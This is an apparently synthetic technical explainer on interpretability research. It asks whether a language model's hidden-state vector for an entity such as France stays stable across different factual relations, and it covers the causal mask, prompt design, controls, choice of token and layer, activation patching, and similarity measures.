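# Stability of entity representations across different factual relations in language models

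## Entities, relations and the vectors that represent them

The stability of an entity representation is the degree to which a language model's internal encoding of a thing, such as France, stays the same when the model is asked for different facts about it. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A good model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The language of France is" with "French". Both answers depend on the word "France", and as the network processes that word, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, investigate whether this vector is the same in both cases and whether a difference would affect the answers.

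Researchers usually write a fact as a triple, such as (France, capital-of, Paris). It consists of an entity, which the question is about, a relation, which is the kind of fact asked for, and an attribute, which is the answer determined by the other two. Much of the literature calls the entity the "subject" and the attribute the "object". A template turns a triple into text. For example, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, convert (Napoleon, place of birth, France) into "Where was Napoleon born?". Some facts do not fit this format because their answer changes over time. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, point out that "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" could be completed with Real Madrid or Juventus, depending on the year. Capitals have this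 problem less often, which is one reason they are so common in this research.

### One prompt on its way through a model

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt typically has five tokens, one per word, and "France" is the fourth. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. Each layer in a stack then revises all five vectors, and a token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) study in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. In that model, "France" has 32 hidden states in this one prompt, so "the vector for France" is ambiguous unless the layer is specified.

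Each layer works by addition. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Some models compute the two terms one after the other and some in parallel.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens, so the word "capital" can influence the vector for France only through attention. At "France", the model compares the current hidden state with those of the tokens it can draw on, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and sums transformed copies of those hidden states, each multiplied by its weight. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned parameters.

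The MLP layer (many papers say "sublayer" or "feed-forward block", since it is one component of a full layer) works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this step as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the hidden state and each detected pattern causes the second matrix to add a stored vector. On that reading, the MLP layers are one place where facts about France can pass from the model's parameters into its hidden state.

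The causal mask lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the comparison score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's attention weight exactly zero. For example, "France" can use information from "The", "capital", "of" and itself, but not from "is". Words after an entity therefore cannot change the entity's vector in models with this design, which are called decoder-only models, as the next section proves.

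The model makes its prediction from the last token of the prompt, "is". After the last layer, it converts that token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should have the highest. Information about France must have reached the last token by then, again through attention.

"France" is a single token, but most names are not. In the news texts that Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) use in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, 87% of the names split into two or more tokens. Researchers therefore usually read the hidden state at the last token of the name, called the entity position, because, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, it is the only token of the name that can attend to all the others.

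### The same entity under two questions

The second prompt, "The language of France is", differs from the first in one word. "France" is the fourth token of both, so its vector is identical in both before the first layer. From the first layer on, attention at "France" can bring in information from "capital" in one prompt and "language" in the other, so the hidden states can differ. How much they differ depends on training, which may have taught the model to use the second word heavily at that position or hardly at all.

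These are relation-first prompts, which name the relation before the entity. "France's capital is" and "France's language is" are entity-first prompts. The causal mask prevents the later relation from affecting the activations at "France", so they are the same in both prompts. Published experiments use both orders. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, allow the relation to come before or after the entity's name and define an entity representation as the activations at the entity position "for a given prompt". This definition does not specify whether two prompts share a representation.

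To ask whether France "has the same representation" in two relation-first prompts is to ask at least three things:

- Vector stability: does the hidden state at the entity position change little when the relation changes?
- Identity stability: does the hidden state still mark France, and stay distinct from those of other entities?
- Functional stability: does a hidden state taken from a prompt about one relation still yield the right answer for another?

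An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose each hidden state had three numbers, with the first two encoding the country and the third encoding the kind of question.

| Entity | In the capital prompt | In the language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| France | (3, 0, 3) | (3, 0, −3) |
| Japan | (0, 3, 3) | (0, 3, −3) |

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two vectors are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two vectors for France have a similarity of 0, while the vectors for France and Japan in the capital prompt have a similarity of 0.5. By this measure, France's vector is more similar to Japan's under the same question than to its own under a different one, so vector stability fails. Identity stability is still perfect, because the first two numbers in each vector always distinguish the countries.

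How a vector functions depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Suppose later layers read the country from the first two numbers and use the final position to determine which fact to supply. Then either France vector would work in either prompt, and moving it would preserve every fact about France. But suppose instead that the model, after processing the word "language", stores only French in the France vector and leaves out Paris. That vector would still unmistakably identify France, but it would be useless for answering a question about the capital. We can't distinguish these two cases from the table alone.

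Two vectors with high cosine similarity can also produce different answers. Changing only a few numbers in a vector of 4,096 barely lowers the cosine similarity, but it changes the answer if the attention heads that supply the answer rely on those few numbers.

Researchers can test the first of the three properties just by comparing the vectors. Morand and colleagues test identity by trying to make the model write out an entity's name from its hidden state alone. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) look for single neurons inside MLP layers that respond consistently at the end of "The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump" and similar phrases. Such a neuron could mark the entity reliably even if thousands of other values changed.

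Testing functional stability requires an intervention. In activation patching, an experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run and observes the output. Here, the experimenter would record the vector for France in the language prompt, insert it at "France" in the capital prompt and check whether the model still answers "Paris". Decoding the vector is not enough, because information can be present in a hidden state without affecting the output. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) bases its study of the capital and language prompts on this distinction between information that is available and information that controls the output. A correct answer after patching also does not prove that the entity's identity was preserved, because Germany's vector, inserted into a question about France's continent, could still produce "Europe".

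### Who relies on stable vectors

Some researchers study a model's knowledge through its hidden states rather than its answers. Gottesman and Geva feed a model the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, average the hidden states at the end of the name over three neighboring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, and train a simple predictor on the result. The predictor's scores correlate at 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, take entity representations from the equally neutral prompt "{} is known for", where the name replaces the braces. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trains a classifier on the hidden state at the last token of a name to predict whether the entity is real or made up.

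Each of these methods uses a vector collected in one setting to support general conclusions about an entity. Those conclusions are safe to the extent that the relevant content of the vector stays the same when the question changes. The correlation Gottesman and Geva report suggests that much of it does, but their result concerns an entity's overall score. The correlation could hold even if the vector gained or lost particular facts from one prompt to the next.

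The stability of an entity's representation also matters for editing facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROME, a method that changes what a model says about an entity by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer. ROME ties the new fact to the entity's key vector, which is the activation inside that layer at the entity position. Because this activation varies with the words before the name, ROME averages it over a set of short texts that end in the name, with openings of 2 to 10 tokens that the model itself generates. The average is useful only if the key vector produced by a real question is close to it. An edit that changes France's capital to Lyon should take effect after both "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is", which favors a stable key. But if the key is the same under every relation, it is also the key when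 someone asks for France's language, and the edit may disturb that answer.

A third group compares results across prompt templates. Two teams may study the same model and the same facts, one with relation-first prompts and the other with entity-first prompts, and reach different conclusions about where the model retrieves an attribute. If the vector at the entity position depends on the words before it, the templates alone could explain the disagreement. Poulis and colleagues find a related effect for the direction in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. An instruction to judge correctness changes that direction considerably. They vary an instruction and read the hidden states at the end of the statement, so their result concerns templates and doesn't show how a change of relation affects an entity's vector.

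### Two opposing pictures

On one view, a model builds a single rich vector for France and then uses the question to select from it. The best-known version is the three-step account of Geva and colleagues. Early MLP layers first enrich the hidden state at the entity position with many attributes of the entity. Information about the relation then reaches the final position, where attention heads then extract the one attribute that the relation specifies. Rohweder and colleagues, summarizing this line of work, describe the enrichment as a lookup that depends largely on the entity's name and much less on the text before it. In the extreme form of this view, the vector already encodes Paris, French, the euro and Europe before the relation has any effect, and the same vector would serve every question.

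There is good reason to expect something like this, because the name often comes first in ordinary text. When a model reaches "France", the text so far may not determine whether the capital, the language or last week's election will follow, so it is useful to prepare many attributes at once. This is also efficient, since the model can process the name in much the same way wherever it occurs.

On the other view, the model has no fixed vector for France. Each hidden state depends on all the text up to that point, and training rewards good predictions rather than constant representations. After "The capital of", it is largely clear which fact about France will be needed, so there is little reason to prepare for other questions. Attention can mix "capital" into the vector for France within the first few layers, and the MLP layers that process this mixture may add Paris and little else. In the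 extreme form of this view, the model encodes the entity anew for each question, and a vector made for one question is of no use for another.

Several recent papers make this view somewhat plausible, though none of them varies the relation in front of a name. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compare a neutral phrase around a word with phrases that stress, for example, the feelings it evokes or its sensory properties. Each concept moves in its own direction and by its own amount, and Hu and colleagues reject the idea that context only shifts a concept slightly around a fixed vector. Niwa and colleagues vary the year in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and find that the hidden state at the end of the name shifts toward the club he played for that year. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically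 over a conversation* (2026) examines the effect of a whole conversation. Information that a model represents as factual at the start can appear as non-factual by the end, although generic information mostly keeps its status.

The two pictures differ only for relation-first prompts, because in entity-first prompts the causal mask gives France the same vector whatever the relation. Under the first picture, the model should still produce "Paris" when an experimenter moves the vector for France from the language prompt into the capital prompt, while under the second it should fail. A model could also fall between the two, by encoding its general stock of facts about France and giving extra weight to the one the prompt has already asked for. The vector would then change with every relation but would still let the model answer all the questions.

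## Setting up the test: prompt order, token and layer

Comparing the vectors for France under two questions requires choosing a prompt order, a token and a layer. The order matters most, because when the entity comes before the question, the result is certain even for an untrained model.

### What the causal mask guarantees

In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. This follows by induction over the layers.

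Before the first layer, $h_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector of token $i$, to which some models add a position vector. No other token influences it.

Now suppose the claim holds at every position after layer $\ell-1$. In layer $\ell$, one attention head computes

$$a_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the comparison score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $W$ is a learned matrix. Because of the causal mask, later tokens drop out of the denominator as well as the sum. Only the hidden states at positions 1 to $i$ remain, and by assumption these depend only on tokens 1 to $i$. The MLP works from the hidden state and attention output at position $i$, so its contribution depends on the same tokens. The new hidden state is the sum of these terms, so the claim also holds after layer $\ell$,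 and therefore after every layer.

"France's capital is" and "France's language is" have the same tokens up to and including "France". At that token, every hidden state and key vector must be the same in both prompts, even in an untrained model with random weights. A cosine similarity of 1 here therefore reflects the architecture and isn't evidence of what the model learned. The guarantee fails if the tokenizer splits the name differently depending on what follows.

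On real hardware the vectors agree only up to rounding, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many prompts it processes at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only this batch size and compared the two vectors at the last prompt token. The relative distance between them is the length of their difference divided by the length of the first. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were identical to the last bit, and those from Gemma-3-4B typically differed by about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, the median distance was 0.5% to 1.3%, depending on the model. Float16, another 16-bit format, produced about one eighth as much noise as bfloat16 in the two models that could run in it.

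Cosine similarity is insensitive to this noise. Two vectors of equal length still have a cosine of 0.99995 when the distance between them is 1% of that length. Other measures are more sensitive. Khatri found that the bfloat16 noise reduced the overlap between a vector's ten nearest neighbors in the two runs to 0.95. The simplest remedy is to use 32-bit numbers, or at least to keep the batch size fixed and not interpret differences smaller than the remaining noise.

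*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final-layer vectors at their last tokens. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Under these assumptions, relation-first prompts such as "The capital of France" and "The language of France" almost surely give different final-layer vectors at "France". This holds even if the prompts continue, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the vector there. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same vector.

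The vectors are therefore known in advance to be exactly equal in entity-first prompts and different in relation-first prompts, so a statistical test that only rejects "no difference" adds nothing. The only open questions are how large the difference is in relation-first prompts, what it consists of and whether it affects the answer.

### Models and prompts that escape the guarantee

The proof fails for models without a causal mask. In bidirectional encoders such as BERT, every token can use information from every other, so "capital" can affect "France" whether it comes before or after it. The same is true of masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, point out that even the blank positions appended for the answer can influence the vector at the end of the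 entity's name, so they include the blanks in the input when they compute key vectors for these models. In such a model, comparing "France's capital is" with "France's language is" is informative.

The causal mask in a decoder-only model prevents tokens from drawing on later ones, but if the prompt repeats the sentence, each token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* to obtain better vectors for whole sentences, which they read only from the second copy. One of their examples contrasts "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". Without repetition, the vectors for "She loves summer" are the same in both. To test whether repetition changes this, they built sentences with identical openings and averaged the vectors of the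 opening in the second copy. In Mistral-7B, these averages were usually more alike when the endings had similar meanings, so information from the endings had reached the openings.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) apply the method to entities in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They turn "Alice went to Paris" into "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris" and read the vector at the second "Alice". This suits their test of whether a model distinguishes entities with ambiguous names, because the information that identifies the entity often comes after the name.

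Repetition causes two problems in a test across relations. The model can copy information from the first "France" into the second, which may make the entity's identity look more stable than it would be in an ordinary question. If the repeated sentence contains the answer, as in "France's capital is Paris", the model can also copy "Paris" from the text into the second "France", and the experimenter may mistake this for recall. It is safer to repeat only the question and to compare second mentions only with other second mentions.

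### A design with eight prompts

The smallest useful design has two entities, two relations and both orders:

| Fact | Entity-first prompt | Relation-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| France, capital | France's capital is | The capital of France is |
| France, language | France's language is | The language of France is |
| Japan, capital | Japan's capital is | The capital of Japan is |
| Japan, language | Japan's language is | The language of Japan is |

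These eight prompts give only six distinct vectors at the entity position, since the four entity-first prompts share one vector for France and one for Japan. There are 28 possible pairs of prompts, but they fall into a few types:

| Example of a pair | What varies before or at the entity position | What the comparison is good for |
|---|---|---|
| France's capital / France's language | Nothing | Checking the equipment |
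| The capital of France / The language of France | The relation | Testing stability |
| The capital of France / The capital of Japan | The entity | Judging whether a relation effect is large |
| The capital of France / The language of Japan | Both | Little by itself |
| France's capital / The capital of France | Word order, position and all preceding text | Little, if one only compares vectors |

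The second row is the test, and the third provides a scale for it. For example, changing the relation could move France's vector by a distance of 10. That is a small effect if changing the country moves the vector by 100, but a large one if changing the country moves it by 12.

Combining all four relation-first prompts gives one more piece of information. Write $h_{FC}$ for the vector at "France" in the capital prompt, $h_{JL}$ for the vector at "Japan" in the language prompt, and so on. Then compute

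$$d = (h_{FC} - h_{FL}) - (h_{JC} - h_{JL})$$

If $d$ is close to zero, changing the relation shifts both countries' vectors in nearly the same way. In the three-number example in the previous section, $d$ is exactly zero. A small $d$ would fit a model that only marks the entity with the kind of question. If the model instead adds information about Paris to one vector and about Tokyo to the other, the shifts should differ and $d$ should be large. But a large $d$ doesn't prove that the model retrieved the capitals, because a nonlinear network can respond differently to the same word next to two countries without retrieving any fact. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing many entities and checking that $d$ is related to the answers.

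Pairs that cross the two orders are hard to interpret because many things change at once, but they are useful in patching experiments. The entity-first vector for France is computed before the model processes any relation. If the model still answers "Paris" when this vector is patched into "The capital of France is", it doesn't need a France vector computed specifically for the capital relation.

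The two prompt orders should also be analyzed separately. Every entity-first pair adds a cosine of 1 to the average, so a dataset with many such pairs will make any model look stable. Hochman and colleagues separated their prompts by order and found no strong effect on how the models retrieved facts, but only a few of their prompts were entity-first. Agarwal uses France, Japan, capitals and languages in much the same way as this design, but at the entity position swaps vectors only between prompts with the same relation and different entities. Those results therefore don't establish what changing the relation does at that position.

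### Controls

"The capital of France is" and "The language of France is" are easy to compare because they differ in one word. Most pairs of relations differ by more than that. "The official language of France is" has an extra word, which moves "France" from the fourth position to the fifth and gives the attention heads at that position another token to draw on. Prompts should therefore have the same number of tokens before the name, counted with the tokenizer of the model under study, since a word may be one token in one model and two in another. The entities should also match. When Hochman and colleagues replace one entity with another, they choose one of the same type, with the same number of tokens in the same positions.

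Grammar is harder to keep constant. In "The person who governs France is", the name is the object of a verb, which could explain a difference from the capital prompt. CounterFact, a dataset of facts that Meng and colleagues compiled and that much later work uses, has separate templates for each relation, such as "{} plays the sport of", so comparing relations with those templates also changes the syntax. Using only relations that fit one frame, such as "The ... of France is", avoids this problem but leaves fewer relations to test.

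Even within one frame, any change of word will move the entity's vector. Comparing this movement with the movement caused by a paraphrase, which keeps the relation the same, shows how much is due to the relation. For example, "The currency of France is" and "The money of France is" express the same relation. If the vectors for France in these two prompts are as far apart as those in the "currency" and "capital" prompts, the experiment has measured sensitivity to wording. Several paraphrases of each relation are better than one, because no two words are perfect synonyms.

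A neutral prefix provides an ordinary vector for France as a reference point. The distance between the capital and language vectors alone doesn't show whether one or both have moved away from it. "This document describes France" is a reasonable choice because it uses Gottesman and Geva's neutral opening and also has three words before the name. But any single phrase has its own effects, so it is better to use a set of openings, such as the 50 that ROME uses for its key vectors. The spread of the vectors across these openings is as useful as their average, because if changing the relation moves the vector less than switching between arbitrary openings, the relation has no special influence on it.

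The model should also know the facts. If it doesn't know the capital of some small country, a difference between that country's two vectors can't show how the model recalls capitals. Meng and colleagues let the model continue each prompt and keep a fact only if the correct answer comes before any other capitalized word. Hochman and colleagues require the correct answer as the very next token and keep 2,000 prompts per model. In the eight-prompt design, the model should answer all eight correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time on each prompt, with independent errors, would get all eight right in only 43% of the sets. The surviving facts will mostly concern famous entities, so the conclusions apply to those.

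A model may also answer correctly without stored knowledge, since "French" is easy to guess from "France" and "Japanese" from "Japan". Capitals and currencies are harder to guess this way, so a serious version of the test should include relations whose answers do not resemble the entity's name.

### Prefixes that are easy to overlook

The prefix includes everything before the name, even text that the experimenter doesn't think of as part of the question. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a block of general instructions, before the user's words. Entity-first prompts still give identical vectors if the system prompt is the same in every run. But if it contains the date, the prefix changes from day to day, and the vectors are no longer guaranteed to match. An instruction such as "Answer with the name of a city" reveals much about the relation before the entity appears.

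Few-shot examples, which are solved cases placed before the real question, have the same effect. For a stability test, "Germany: Berlin. Italy: Rome. France:" is a relation-first prompt, although it looks entity-first because it contains no relation word and its last line starts with the entity. The two examples make it clear that the answer should be a capital, and the vector for France can reflect this. Replacing the examples with "Germany: German. Italy: Italian." changes the relation, but it also changes other words in the prompt.

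In a prompt like "France's capital is", the entity's name may be the first token, and first tokens have abnormal vectors in many models. Starting every prompt with the same short opening avoids this.

### Which token to read

The classic evidence for reading the last token of the name comes from causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle":

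1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

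If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ is its probability after the experimenter restores hidden state $h$, the indirect effect of that hidden state is

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 of the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. A second group of influential hidden states was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Park and Jo repeated the procedure in 2026 with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, and again found an influential early site at the last token of the name. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, where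 every token of the name can attend to the whole name.

Causal tracing shows where information about the entity affects the answer. It does not test stability, because the restored hidden state comes from the same prompt and therefore the same relation.

The last token of a name is also not always the decisive one. Meng and colleagues found that a model's answer about the manufacturer of Windows Media Player depended on the hidden states at "Windows", and its answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric on those at "Mitsubishi". In such cases, the vector at the last token could change considerably with the relation without affecting the answer, or stay the same while the vector that matters changed. Single-token names like "France" avoid the problem, but a study limited to them covers only a small part of what models know.

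Morand and colleagues tested how much of a longer name its last token contains. They take the hidden state at the end of a name and feed it to the model in place of an ordinary starting vector, followed by one trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. That second vector is the same for all names and is the only thing they train for a given layer. This technique is the basis of their Entity Lens, which displays the entity that a model associates with each token of a text. The results for their best models were:

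| What the model has to write out | From the hidden state alone | With the original text also available |
|---|---|---|
| Names of entities | 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

The gap between the two rows suggests that models assemble names differently from arbitrary strings. Still, models failed to reproduce about a third of the names exactly from the last token alone. How common a name was mattered more than how many tokens it had. Some failures were arguably successes. For example, the model produced "Yangon" from the vector for "Rangoon", which is another name for the same city. Exact matching therefore underestimates how often a vector identifies its entity.

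The main alternative is to average the vectors of all tokens in the name. Before the first layer, averaging raised exact reconstruction from 33% to 51% in the 32-layer model Phi-2, and it also helped in later layers. However, it can lose the order of the tokens, and "ITALY" was reconstructed as "YALIT". More important here, averaging made it harder to get from an entity to a related one, such as from a landmark to its country. An average may therefore be better for testing whether a vector still identifies its entity, and the last token for testing whether it still leads to the right facts.

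The last token of the whole prompt is a poor substitute for either. At that position, the relation has already affected the vector in both orders, so even "France's capital is" and "France's language is" give different vectors. A study that uses this position to show that "the representation of France" changes has measured how the model prepares its answer. Springer and colleagues also found a practical problem with using final tokens to represent a text. Adding one random token to the end of each sentence made their comparisons unreliable.

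### Which layer, and which vector

A comparison before the first layer is as uninformative as one with entity-first prompts, because attention has not yet acted. In the next few layers, the model may not yet have combined the parts of a longer name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that attention at the end of the name has a strong effect in the earliest layers of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and suggests that the model is gathering the parts of the name there.

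In late layers the vector can lose its influence. Agarwal replaced the vector at the entity position with one from a prompt about another entity, and in early and middle layers the model switched to the other entity's answer in 90 to 100% of cases. In late layers it did so in only 2 to 4%, because the information had already moved to the final position. Several measurements give an idea of where the useful range lies:

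| What happens at the entity position | Model | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the vector helps most (Meng and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL | 15 of 48 |
| Further processing becomes unnecessary, on average (Hochman and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 of 32 |
| The same | Qwen3 8B | 8.0 of 36 |
| Replacing the vector loses its effect (Agarwal) | Llama-3-8B | 20 to 22 of 32 |
| The same | Qwen2.5-3B | 32 of 36 |

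Hochman and colleagues obtained the figures in the second and third rows by copying the entity's vector from one layer into all later layers, so that those layers no longer changed it. They looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. For some facts this was layer 15 or even 20, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular fact.

Another experiment by Hochman and colleagues gives a further reason not to rely on one layer. They kept the entity's vector from that sufficient layer onward but replaced its earlier vectors with those of a different entity. Llama then failed on 45% of the facts and Qwen on 56%, so other tokens had evidently drawn on the earlier vectors too. An entity's vector could therefore be stable at layer 10 even if its vector at layer 5 is unstable and also contributes to the answer.

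It is best to report every layer, especially since models add attributes to the entity's vector over many layers. A researcher who needs a single number should choose the layer using separate data, because picking the layer with the highest or lowest similarity after seeing the results will make the vectors look more or less stable than they are. Models with different numbers of layers are easier to compare by relative depth. For example, entities separate best about a fifth of the way through the models that Sakata and colleagues studied.

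Research on editing usually requires the key vector instead of the hidden state. In models that run attention before the MLP, the key vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$k_i^{(\ell)} = \sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma\left(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

where $\gamma$ rescales its input to a standard size, $W_{\text{in}}$ is the first matrix of the MLP layer and $\sigma$ is its nonlinear function. In Phi-2, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers and a key vector has 10,240. The rescaling removes differences in overall length, and the nonlinear function suppresses some changes and lets others through. A cosine of 0.9 between two hidden states consequently does not imply a cosine of 0.9 between the corresponding keys.

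Key vectors also overlap across entities. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, computed them for 10,000 entities and identified a shared part that is similarly active for most of them. They remove it before editing because it can spread a change to unrelated entities. In a stability test, this shared part makes any two keys look alike, including those of France and Japan. Keys are the right choice for predicting whether an edit will carry over to another question, while hidden states are the right choice for studying what the rest of the network receives.

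### Signs of a faulty set-up

Several results point to an error in the procedure rather than a discovery about the model:

- Entity-first vectors differ by more than rounding. The prompts may have different openings or tokens, or the program may have added padding in front of the shorter prompt without correcting the positions.
- Relation-first vectors are identical at every layer. The program is probably reading a token before the relation word, or reusing stored activations from the previous prompt.
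- Relation-first vectors already differ before the first layer. The names are then at different positions or have different tokens, or the layer numbering is off by one. Some software counts the starting vectors as layer 0, while other software gives that number to the first real layer.
- France and Japan have the same vector in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". This is what happens if the program reads "of" instead of the name.
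- Some values are infinite or undefined. Khatri found that Gemma-3-4B exceeds the range of float16, which left every hidden state recorded from the middle of the model onward unusable.
- Patching a vector into the run it came from changes the answer. This should have no effect, and in Agarwal's experiments the model kept its original answer at least 99.2% of the time.

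## Measuring how far an entity's vector moves

The vectors for France in "The capital of France is" and "The language of France is" can look almost identical by one measure and very different by another.

### Three measures for a pair of vectors

The cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $a \cdot b$ is their dot product and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. It can be as low as −1, for opposite directions. It ignores length, so a vector and its double have a cosine of 1. A few very large coordinates can also dominate it. If one coordinate is 300 in both vectors and the other 4,095 are all 1 or −1, the cosine is about 0.96 even when those 4,095 values are unrelated.

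The normalized squared distance, which Park and colleagues use for key vectors, is

$$rd(a,b) = \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2}$$

One way to measure how far an entity's vector moves is to divide the squared distance between the old and new vectors by the sum of their squared lengths. The result is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones. When the two vectors have the same length, it equals 1 minus their cosine. Unlike the cosine, this measure responds to changes in length, but it doesn't separate them from changes in direction. A value of 0.2 could mean that the vector doubled in length without turning, or that it kept its length and turned until the cosine was 0.8.

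Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, compare key vectors by their whitened similarity:

$$\beta(k, k_*) = k^\top C^{-1} k_*$$

Here $k_*$ is a reference key, and the matrix $C$, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, describes how large keys usually are in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ shrinks a key's components in directions where keys are usually large and magnifies them where keys are usually small. Yan and colleagues then divide by the reference key's similarity to itself, so an unchanged key scores 1.

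In the editing method ROME, this ratio is the fraction of an edit at $k_*$ that carries over to another key $k$. If the edit changes the MLP layer's output at $k_*$ by some vector, it changes the output at $k$ by that vector times $\beta(k,k_*)/\beta(k_*,k_*)$, so a key with a ratio of 0.4 receives 40% of the edit. For other purposes the ratio can mislead, because a small movement in a magnified direction lowers it as much as a large movement in other directions. It can also exceed 1, since doubling $k$ doubles the ratio.

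### A worked example

Here are four invented vectors. The first coordinate is the same in all of them, the second encodes the country and the third encodes the relation.

| Entity | Capital prompt | Language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| France | (10, 3, 1) | (10, 3, −1) |
| Japan | (10, −3, 1) | (10, −3, −1) |

The measures give these results:

| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after subtracting the mean | Squared distance | Whitened similarity |
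|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital / France, language | 0.98 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| France, capital / Japan, capital | 0.84 | −0.8 | 36 | 0.33 |
| France, capital / Japan, language | 0.82 | −1 | 40 | −0.33 |

The raw cosine of 0.98 between France's capital and language vectors overstates their stability, because the large first coordinate makes any two of these vectors look alike. Even the capital vectors of France and Japan have a cosine of 0.84. Subtracting the mean of the four vectors, (10, 0, 0), turns France's capital vector into (0, 3, 1) and its language vector into (0, 3, −1), with a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Japan's capital vector becomes (0, −3, 1), and its cosine with France's capital vector is −0.8.

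For the whitened column, $C$ is computed from the four vectors themselves. It is diagonal, with entries 100, 9 and 1, so after whitening each coordinate counts equally, and flipping the sign of any one lowers the score from 1 to a third. Asking a different question about France therefore lowers the score as much as replacing France with Japan, although the original vector moves only a third as far.

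### Subtracting the mean in real models

The large shared coordinate in the example imitates anisotropy, a common tendency of language models' vectors to point in a narrow range of directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines between random pairs of vectors, at the layers it examines most closely, of 0.86 in BLOOM-560M and up to 0.99 in several other models. In a model with an average of 0.99, a cosine of 0.98 between France's two vectors could be lower than the cosine between two unrelated texts.

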